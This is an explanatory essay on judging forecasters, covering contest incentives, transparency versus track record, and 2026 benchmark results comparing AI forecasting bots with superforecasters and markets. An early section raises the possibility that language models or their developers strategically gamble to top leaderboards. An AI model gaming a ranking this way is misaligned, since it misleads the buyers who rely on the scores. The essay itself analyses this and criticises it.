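The gamblers are much worse on average, but one of them will almost certainly win the contest. If ten honest people compete against a single gambler, the gambler has about a 50% chance of coming first. More questions don't help the honest forecasters, because all the answers depend on the same election. A buyer who hires the winner expecting a score of 0.09 on the next set of questions could get an average of 0.41 if the winner gambles again.

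*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which the hidden event moves the other probabilities only to two-thirds or one-third, and a gambler still wins if there are enough questions.

Some contestants choose their forecasts strategically. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data science platform Kaggle. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

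Even a single question can create the problem. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and a rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which he thinks has a 20% chance. If he claims 95% instead, he wins whenever the event happens, which he thinks has an 80% chance.

Forecasting platforms also reward rank. Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) found that cash prizes for the top few places in Metaculus tournaments gave people a reason to distort their probabilities and withhold useful information. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by rank too, but their continued accuracy the next year suggests that most of them hadn't simply gambled.

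AI developers have a similar incentive when a high place on a leaderboard attracts customers. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble like this, partly because they often answer related questions inconsistently. But even if nobody intends to gamble, when many models lean towards different election results, the one that happened to lean the right way will rank highest.

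Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks a single winner by a fixed rule can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery that gives more accurate forecasters better odds, though an accurate forecaster can still lose. Paying everyone according to a proper score also removes the incentive to gamble, but costs more to administer than a single prize.

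A buyer who has only a leaderboard can check whether the leader's best answers all depended on the same event and, if so, count them as one success. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates each time, so that any one election affects only one period. A gambler who bets everything on a toss-up in each of four periods has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing right every time.

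## What does seeing the method add to knowing the record?

A buyer who can examine a forecaster's method can judge the forecast before the outcome is known. Researchers disagree about how much this is worth. Some advise clients to reject forecasters who cannot justify their methods. Others argue that a reliable source deserves trust even if nobody understands how it works, just as patients trust some drugs that nobody can fully explain.

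### The case for checking the method

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) describes a manager whose consultant uses the latest statistical techniques to predict where new stores will be profitable. The manager doesn't understand the procedure, but the model fits past data closely, colleagues are impressed, and the forecasts favour investing. None of this is good evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because a flexible enough model can fit random variation in past data as well as real patterns. The paper recommends that the manager check whether the consultant followed procedures that reduced errors in experiments. Its checklist has 28 guidelines, such as combining forecasts from different methods and being cautious about extending trends. It reports 150 relevant comparisons, all of which supported the guidelines, and following a single guideline reduced errors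 by 28% on average.

Armstrong and Green (2017), in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, advise clients to ask which methods a forecaster will use and why, and to find another forecaster if the reasons are poor. If the method is not among the 17 they consider valid, they advise the client to ask for evidence that it produces smaller errors than those 17 do.

This advice is most useful when the forecaster has no record. A consultant who has never forecast store profits might estimate the size of a local market and the store's share of it separately, then multiply the two. In three studies that Armstrong and Green cite, people who broke problems into parts like this reduced their errors by 42%. The client is then relying on the method's track record rather than the consultant's. That record is relevant only if the new problem resembles those in the studies and the consultant applies the method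 competently.

A checklist can also mislead. In an earlier audit, Armstrong and Green concluded that the global warming forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change violated 72 of 89 relevant forecasting principles. The audit checked whether climate scientists had followed rules that Armstrong had helped write, many of them tested on business and economic data. It did not measure the forecasts' errors, and the world has kept warming. There is also little evidence that disclosure itself improves accuracy. The 2014 checklist includes a guideline to disclose methods fully for independent audits, but only one of the 150 comparisons concerned this guideline, and it gave no figure for the improvement in accuracy.

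The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build understandable models from the start, instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She answers the usual objection, that simple models are less accurate, with the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Complexity also creates opportunities for mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 inputs with a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

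Understanding a model can even help make it more accurate. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%. They improved performance much more by interpreting the results, which helped them correct the data and discover false assumptions.

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns data already organised into meaningful variables, such as age and number of convictions. A person or language model that forecasts a strike from news reports doesn't start with such variables, so the three-rule model doesn't show that a simple formula could do as well.

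Her argument about outside information applies more widely. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know about the omission cannot combine the score sensibly with the facts of the case. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a model predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, and anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. But Feddersen (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* that such a correction helps only if the model has left the fact out. Otherwise the user counts it twice. If the port authority's staff learn that the union has a new leader, they can adjust the documented model's 40%, because they can see that leadership is not one of its variables. They cannot tell whether to adjust the opaque forecast of 70%, which may already reflect the news.

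### The case for judging reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, point out that no human can check every step of a large computer simulation. If reasonable belief in the results required such a check, people could hardly believe any simulation. Durán and Formanek argue that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup of espresso from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky cup from an unreliable one, makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, and the customer does not need to know how the machine works.

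They call this view computational reliabilism, and it demands more than a good score. Durán and Formanek give four grounds for considering a simulation reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether several different models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
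- expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself

Someone has to examine the code to verify it, but that person does not have to be the user. A consultancy that offers only a list of past successes falls well short of this standard. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general.

The ethicist Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Electroconvulsive therapy is effective for severe depression, though its mechanism is still unclear. Doctors who accept these treatments because they work seem to apply a double standard if they reject an accurate algorithm because they cannot explain it.

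The comparison with drugs is a good defence of opaque methods that have passed a test as demanding as a clinical trial. A large trial gives the same compound to hundreds or thousands of patients and compares them with a group who did not receive it. Few political forecasters have answered that many independent questions. Grimmer and colleagues found that election records are too short to show skill, so a buyer choosing between two election models has little except their methods to judge them by.

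Medicine also has the advantage that aspirin is the same molecule every year and works on much the same biology. A forecasting firm can replace its staff or software, and the world it forecasts also changes. Suppose a new law requires unions to give two months' notice of a strike. A reader of the documented dock-strike model can see that its data predate the law and work out which estimates to distrust. A buyer with only a record may discover the problem only after several failures. The danger is greatest in an emergency. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin cites machine-learning models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

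Inspection is less dependable when the forecaster has an interest in the answer. It would expose a consultancy that told the port authority 55% when its own model gave 20%. But a consultancy could also choose whichever defensible assumptions make rerouting look attractive, then disclose them all. Armstrong and colleagues recommend hiding a forecast's purpose from the people who make it, although they found no experiments testing this.

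Scores can reveal a bias that is hard to see in the method, as long as the forecaster does not choose which forecasts count. Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight said he preferred "fairly conservative choices", which protect a forecaster from looking foolish after an upset. Gelman and colleagues note that events his site gave a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and those it gave an 80% chance happened 88% of the time. They would expect this pattern from a cautious forecaster, although the figures come from only a few elections.

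### What inspection found in two election models

Gelman's analysis of FiveThirtyEight's simulated elections shows what an outsider can find without seeing any code. Besides the odd relationship between New Jersey and Alaska, *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* reports a correlation of −0.42 between Donald Trump's vote shares in Washington state and Mississippi. Trump won Mississippi in 90% of the simulations in which he lost Washington, as everyone expected him to, but in only 31% of those in which he won it. Gelman found this implausible, as he did the New Jersey result, because such an upset would probably be part of a national one.

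The problem affected more than these far-fetched cases. Imagine 50 states of equal size, where the forecast for each has a standard deviation of s and the errors in any two states have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the national forecast is then

s × √((1 + 49ρ) / 50)

A forecaster who wants a national standard deviation of 3 percentage points needs 3.3 points in each state if the correlation between states is 0.8, but 5.4 points if it is 0.3. If the correlations are too low, a forecaster who wants a sensible national range will therefore make the state ranges too wide. Gelman and colleagues suspected that this had happened in Florida, where FiveThirtyEight's 95% range for Joe Biden's share of the two-party vote ran from 42% to 60%, although polls there put him at 52%.

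Scoring could not have exposed the fault in the Washington simulations, because Trump lost Washington and nobody could observe how Mississippi would have voted if he had won it. But inspection did not settle whether the simulations were wrong either. A commenter on Gelman's post argued that an upset on that scale would more likely have a local cause, in which case it would reveal little about other states. Gelman's objection depends on his knowledge of elections, and a buyer without that knowledge would have to decide which expert to believe.

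The Economist, whose model Gelman helped to build, published all its code, but the model still had serious problems and the team had to overhaul it during the campaign. Silver was one of the people who had pointed out that Biden's chance of winning the popular vote looked too high, and he could see this from the published probability alone. In *some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), Gelman judged that The Economist's model had been overconfident. He thought FiveThirtyEight's had strange correlations but no such bias. For a user who relied mainly on the national forecast, the open model's overconfidence may have been the more dangerous fault.

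Openness did help readers judge how far to trust particular numbers. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* explains that the team assumed errors followed a normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. They had tried a distribution that made such errors more common, but it hardly changed the forecast when Biden's chance was about 85%. Once his chance reached 95%, the assumption mattered much more. A reader who knew this had a specific reason to treat the 95% with caution.

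Seeing the steps behind a forecast can also show that two sources disagree less than they seem to. At one point The Economist gave Biden an 87% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 71%. But their forecasts of his vote share were close, at about 54%, give or take 2 points, and 53%, give or take 3. In Gelman and colleagues' simplified version of the calculation, lowering Biden's expected share by half a point reduces his chance of winning by about 6 percentage points.

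### Do people use a forecast better when they can see how it works?

Feddersen tested this with people recruited online in the United States who worked in management or sales, or were studying for such jobs. Each played a product manager responsible for 14-day sales forecasts for three food products, based on real Walmart data. An algorithm supplied the forecasts, which participants could change before approving. They earned 20 cents for each percentage point by which they reduced the algorithm's error, up to $1 per product.

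One group saw only past sales and the forecast. A second group also saw the components the algorithm added together. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, the algorithm started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, for a forecast of about 70. A third group saw the components and could redraw them.

| | Forecast only | Components shown | Components shown and adjustable |
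|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Share of forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Size of changes, relative to the algorithm's total error | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Final error, relative to the algorithm's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of relative error | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

All three groups made the forecasts worse, by 5% to 8% on average. People who saw the components interfered less than those who saw only the forecast, but the difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant. The group that could adjust the components left more forecasts alone but sometimes made enormous changes, because redrawing one line could alter the whole forecast. Feddersen describes the attitude of the people who saw no explanation as "ignorance is bliss". They were the most satisfied, and they rated their understanding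 of the model higher than the people who could redraw its components did.

The experiment tested transparency under unfavorable conditions. Participants had little chance of improving the forecasts because they had no outside information to add, but the bonus encouraged them to try. Many of those who saw the components found the display confusing and wanted more time to learn it. More experienced workers may have chosen the version without explanations because it took less time for the same pay. The results show that disclosure can reduce needless adjustments without making the final forecast noticeably better, but they don't show how a trained analyst with inside knowledge would use an open model.

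Visible errors may affect trust more than explanations do. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use algorithmic advice. In the experiments that Feddersen reviews, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was still more accurate than human judgement. This makes it hard to get users to judge a source by its record, because every honest record contains mistakes. A port authority that sees a 90% forecast fail may drop a source whose 90% forecasts succeed nine times out of ten. Transparency may not solve this, since Feddersen also cites evidence that people distrust an algorithm if its explanation makes it look too simple.

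People who work with forecasts say they value both kinds of evidence. In *Trusting Forecasts*, Önkal, Gönül and De Baets (2019) surveyed 134 practising forecasters in Turkey, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. The forecasters rated their trust in statistical forecasts at 3.51 and in experts' forecasts at 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they showed no general aversion to algorithms. Those who considered themselves more expert cared more about knowing which statistical techniques produced a forecast. These are opinions about trust, though, and Feddersen's participants show that satisfaction with a forecast is a poor guide to its accuracy.

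### Does a language model's written reasoning count as disclosure?

A language model that puts the chance of a strike at 70% can also write a page of reasons. Rudin's criticism of explanations applies to those reasons, even though they look like the kind of method she wants people to be able to read. An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still be wrong about what produced them.

Her example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The journalists fitted a simple equation to the tool's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that the tool may use age and criminal history in a more complicated way than the equation could represent. Since both are correlated with race, the equation could have included an effect of race that was not in COMPAS. Even an explanation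 that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

A language model's rationale is harder to assess than ProPublica's equation, because it is prose about a single answer, with no testable claim about other cases. But a user can test it by changing the information given to the model. Suppose the rationale for the 70% forecast is only about wage demands. The port authority's staff could delete a paragraph about the union's strike fund from the background material and ask again. If the forecast drops to 45%, the rationale left out something that affected the forecast. If the staff delete the wage demands and the forecast stays at 70%, the stated reason probably had little influence. They would need to run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The test also covers only the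 facts that someone thinks to change, so passing it would not prove the rationale complete.

An incomplete rationale can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and justify their decisions, and can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Likewise, if a forecast's rationale gave the wrong expiry date for the dockers' contract, the port authority's staff would have a reason to doubt the forecast.

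Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at producing plausible justifications for themselves, and that forecasts are a way to test those justifications. A buyer deciding whether a model's rationales deserve attention can check whether forecasts with convincing rationales are more accurate than the rest. This check can show whether the rationales help predict accuracy, even if they don't describe how the model reached its answers.

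### Reasons that a decision maker can use

A decision maker needs to be able to explain and revise a forecast, as well as trust its accuracy. If the port authority reroutes its cargo, its director may have to defend the $500,000 cost to a board. "Our source is usually right" is a legitimate defence, but the board can do little with it except accept or reject the source. If the director says the forecast depends on the union rejecting Friday's offer, a board member who knows the negotiators can challenge that assumption. The staff also know to revise the forecast on Friday, and in which direction, whereas with an opaque forecast they have to wait for the source to issue a new number.

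Harford argues that the process of forecasting is often valuable in itself. He compares buying a forecast from an AI system to having one write an essay. The result may be excellent, but the buyer misses the thinking that drafting requires. A good scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think about the future in a structured way. Harford also cites research in which Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. These are good reasons for an organisation to make its own forecasts, but they don't make a bought forecast less accurate. The port authority could hold its own discussion and also buy the opaque forecast.

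It is less clear that managers want to be involved. Önkal and colleagues asked their respondents how much various factors affected their trust in a forecast, and being consulted during its preparation was the only one with an average rating below the midpoint. Involvement can also do harm if people express their ownership of a forecast by changing it, as most of Feddersen's participants did. Organisations can limit the harm by making people explicitly request a change to a statistical forecast or give a reason for it. In an experiment by Paul Goodwin, cited by Feddersen, this reduced harmful changes while preserving the useful ones.

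## How accurate are language models on questions nobody can yet answer?

By the autumn of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters in the two main live tests, ForecastBench and a series of Metaculus tournaments. Neither test shows that the AI systems are more accurate, and where a market price already exists, most add little or nothing to it. Progress has been fast. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a language-model system with news search that was nearly as accurate as a crowd of competitive forecasters. That same year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the median forecast of twelve models and that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions.

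### How a forecasting bot works

A forecasting bot is a program that collects information about a question, passes it to one or more language models and turns their answers into a probability without human help. Suppose the port authority asks a bot for the chance of a dock strike before the end of June. The bot might first split the question into parts, such as when the contract expires, whether union members have authorised a strike, and how often similar disputes have led to strikes. It searches for articles on each part and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. It then prompts a model for a probability, providing the question, the resolution rule, the date and a summary of the research.

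Metaculus gives its own bots a simple prompt. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

Because a model can give different answers to the same question, most successful bots run a model several times or use several models. If four runs give 66%, 68%, 70% and 72%, and a fifth gives 10% because it misread the resolution rule, the average is 57% but the median is 68%. Some developers have another model read all the reasoning and choose the final number. Developers can also correct the result for the bot's past miscalibration.

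The company Cassi AI combines most of these steps, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results by relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026, runs several search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Metaculus warns that this description comes from the bot's maker and does not explain why the bot won. Few developers test their design choices in controlled experiments, so nobody knows which steps matter most.

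AI agents can do a lot of research quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) describes an agent from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, that read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, although it still can't handle some web pages.

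For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a bot from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The bot answered 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. Preseen's bot gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because all three could have relied on the same published research and the answer won't be known until 2040.

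### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which gives entrants 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public statistics. One example, from *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a particular month than its average over the previous year. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. One leaderboard ranks language models without tools. The tournament leaderboard also accepts systems that use search, extra training or combinations of models.

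Superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's systems are answering different ones, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's score. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the market probability is 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

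Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well all the entrants did on them. The comparison with superforecasters depends on models that answered questions in both periods. If superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats the same model by 0.02 on later ones, the method would place the new system 0.01 behind the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question. This assumes the old model was equally good at both sets, and a longer chain of models leaves more room for error.

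In autumn 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026. It tested whether each leading system's score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance could explain. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

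A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. They may still differ in accuracy, because a test on too few questions can miss a real difference. The gap in scores is small. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, Harford reports 68.8 for the best AI system and 68.9 for superforecasters. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

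The systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first, matching them in May. By July, 17 submissions were ahead on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. The institute thinks dataset questions may suit language models because they reward looking up data and calculating past frequencies. It considers market questions a better test of judgement about unusual events, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

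The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, that the ranking could change as more questions resolve, and that the 95% intervals of many systems overlap substantially. It concluded that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

More AI forecasts cannot remove all of this uncertainty, because the superforecasters' record is small and hardly growing. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. *The copier line* estimates that they beat the market on those questions by an average of 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. The uncertainty about the superforecasters' score is therefore almost as large as the 0.02 gap between them and GPT-4.5.

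The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. In October, Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and on November 19 *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July finding.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions at the same time, so it doesn't need to adjust for difficulty. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Ten of Metaculus's Pro forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

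The organisers then compared a team of ten Pros with a team of ten bots, combining each team's forecasts mostly by taking the median. They chose the ten bots with the best scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome, and it is negative when the bots did worse. The last column of the table illustrates each average score with a yes-or-no question. It shows the probability a bot team with that score would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 70%.

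| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 69.8% |

The bots showed no clear sign of catching up with the Pros in the first four seasons. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead was highly statistically significant (Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001). By spring 2026, most of the gap had disappeared, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

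The summer result looks even closer but is less precise. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval of roughly −7 to 6. A bot team with a true score of either −5 or +5 could easily have produced this result. Wilson also found that the improvement since spring was too small to be significant. The two seasons are good evidence that the large gap of 2025 has gone, but they cannot show which team is now better.

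A buyer is more likely to use one bot than a team of ten. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the individual rankings, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of them did so in summer. Individual rankings depend more on luck than team scores do, but they suggest that the best individual forecasters in both seasons were still human.

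Specialised bots have also moved ahead of general models given a simple prompt and a news search. One of Metaculus's simple bots won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten, and only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. Alexander estimated in November that general models were about six months behind specialised bots. Part of this lag comes from live testing, since Wilson (2026) published the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, in September, when developers could already use newer models.

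Metaculus sells the services of its Pro forecasters, so it has some interest in their reputation. But it also runs the bot contest and attracts entrants to it, and it reported in both of its 2026 analyses that the Pros' lead was not significant.

Researchers disagree about whether the bots will now overtake people. Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan as predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. Alexander expects bots to be much better forecasters than the best people by mid-2027 if the trend continues. The near-ties of 2026 are consistent with both views, so the next few seasons will be more informative than the last two.

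### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions that is open to anyone. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a Preseen bot came third. In July, Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. In the interim standings on August 20, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the human forecaster benshindel had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup has no winner yet, as Metaculus (2026) lists its end date as January 1, 2027.

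The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against Pros. It has few questions and many contestants, so the winner has usually been lucky as well as skilled. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people who had finished in the spring top ten were there again, and the bot Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th.

Rankings in the Cup also depend on which contestants they include. One of Metaculus's own bots, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring, in the top 3%. But most contestants answered only some of the questions. Metaculus reports that the bot also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

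### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the ForecastBench result a week after it appeared. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared continually improving AI systems with a single snapshot of human performance. Thirty-nine superforecasters had each forecast once, in July 2024, working largely alone. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also complains that many of the benchmark's questions are unlike the ones its clients ask.

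The objection is right that ForecastBench did not test what a customer gets by hiring a team of superforecasters to follow a question for three months. But AI systems also submit their market forecasts only once, without updating them. A bot can rerun its research every morning for a few dollars, so it isn't obvious that people would gain more from updating. The superforecasters' benchmark score also comes from the median of their forecasts, which already includes much of the benefit of combining opinions, though not the benefit of discussing them.

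The passage of time matters less on market questions than Good Judgment suggests, because the institute measures each forecaster against the market on the same questions. The comparison could still be unfair if one group had questions on which the market was easier to beat, but *The copier line* found that adjusting for the mix of questions would change the superforecasters' advantage only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Time matters more on dataset questions, because the comparison there depends on the chain of models between 2024 and 2026.

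Metaculus's tournaments provide a more recent human baseline. Good Judgment cited them in its own favour, noting that Pros had led language models "by a large margin" in every contest. That was true of the 2025 contests, but the spring 2026 analysis, published six weeks after Good Judgment's statement, found no significant lead. These tournaments still don't measure the value of updating, because Metaculus scores each forecast at a single moment.

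Testing superforecasters again would settle some of these arguments, but the new test would measure something slightly different from the first. De Neufville, who has changed his mind about whether language models can forecast, points out that top human forecasters now use AI for research. Unless the institute forbids this, the next human baseline will be a score for people working with AI.

### What would copying the market score?

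For each market question, ForecastBench's tournament gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices. The model submitted the exact price it was given on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. A model can therefore score well on questions about wars and elections without making any judgement about them.

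*The copier line* calculates how well. On August 11, 2026, the average Brier score of market prices on the day forecasts were due was 0.0769. The prices in the prompt were ten days older and therefore slightly worse, by about 0.0076. On the Brier Index, an entrant who copied them without change would score

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) ≈ 70.9

The table compares this with other scores on market questions.

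| Forecast | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's test models, without prices or tools | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the prices | 68.1 |
| The supplied price, copied | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date, copied | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without market prices, search or other tools, the test models were hardly better than always answering 50%. Giving them prices improved their scores greatly, but their adjustments made the forecasts worse than the price itself. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the price would have.

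These numbers can only be compared if they were calculated on the same date. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August even though none of their forecasts had changed. The formula adds the average difficulty of all the market questions before converting the score, and that average had risen by 37%. Someone who compared the superforecasters' April score with an AI system's August score would greatly underestimate the system.

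Of the 527 entries that the analysis tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The analysis describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters saw, but the test uses scores that the institute calculated from the price on the due date. That later price was more accurate, so the test was somewhat harder than the description implies, and some of the 442 may have matched the price they were given.

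Two entries came close to passing. Without the correction, Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had 0.017. The pseudonymous author argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had named them three weeks earlier. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom Tetlock's team selected years before on other questions. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for ranking high on the same leaderboard. Cassi's results on questions that opened after July would be a fairer test.

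A forecaster who cannot beat the market may still improve on its price. Suppose that prices are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and a forecaster by 12, and that their errors are unrelated. Their average would typically be wrong by √(10² + 12²) / 2, or about 8 points. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested for such improvements in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. General-purpose language models added almost nothing to the price, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, although this comparison covers only the one round they took part in.

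Defenders of the benchmark can fairly reply that the superforecasters had the same help, since they saw the prices too and at least one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". They can also point out that copying cannot explain why so many systems do well on dataset questions, which have no market price. But the objection still matters a great deal to a buyer, who needs a forecasting system to improve on the market price when a liquid market exists. For a question that probably has no market, such as whether there will be a strike at one port, the buyer needs to know how the system performs without a price, and its score on ForecastBench's market questions does not show this.

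Metaculus's tournaments are more helpful here because the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. A bot that searches the web may still find prices for similar questions on sites such as Polymarket, even if nobody tells it to look there.

### Interest rate decisions

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. Harford, a columnist for the newspaper, summarises the result as no better or worse than the market. Good Judgment gives a fuller account, although it has an interest in the outcome. The newspaper backtested the system on past decisions, going back to November 2024, and tried to exclude information from after each forecast date.

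The system's written reasons suggest that it matched the market because it drew on market prices. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices among its starting points. For the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that starts from the market price and moves little from it will usually be about as accurate as the market, whether or not it understands monetary policy. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

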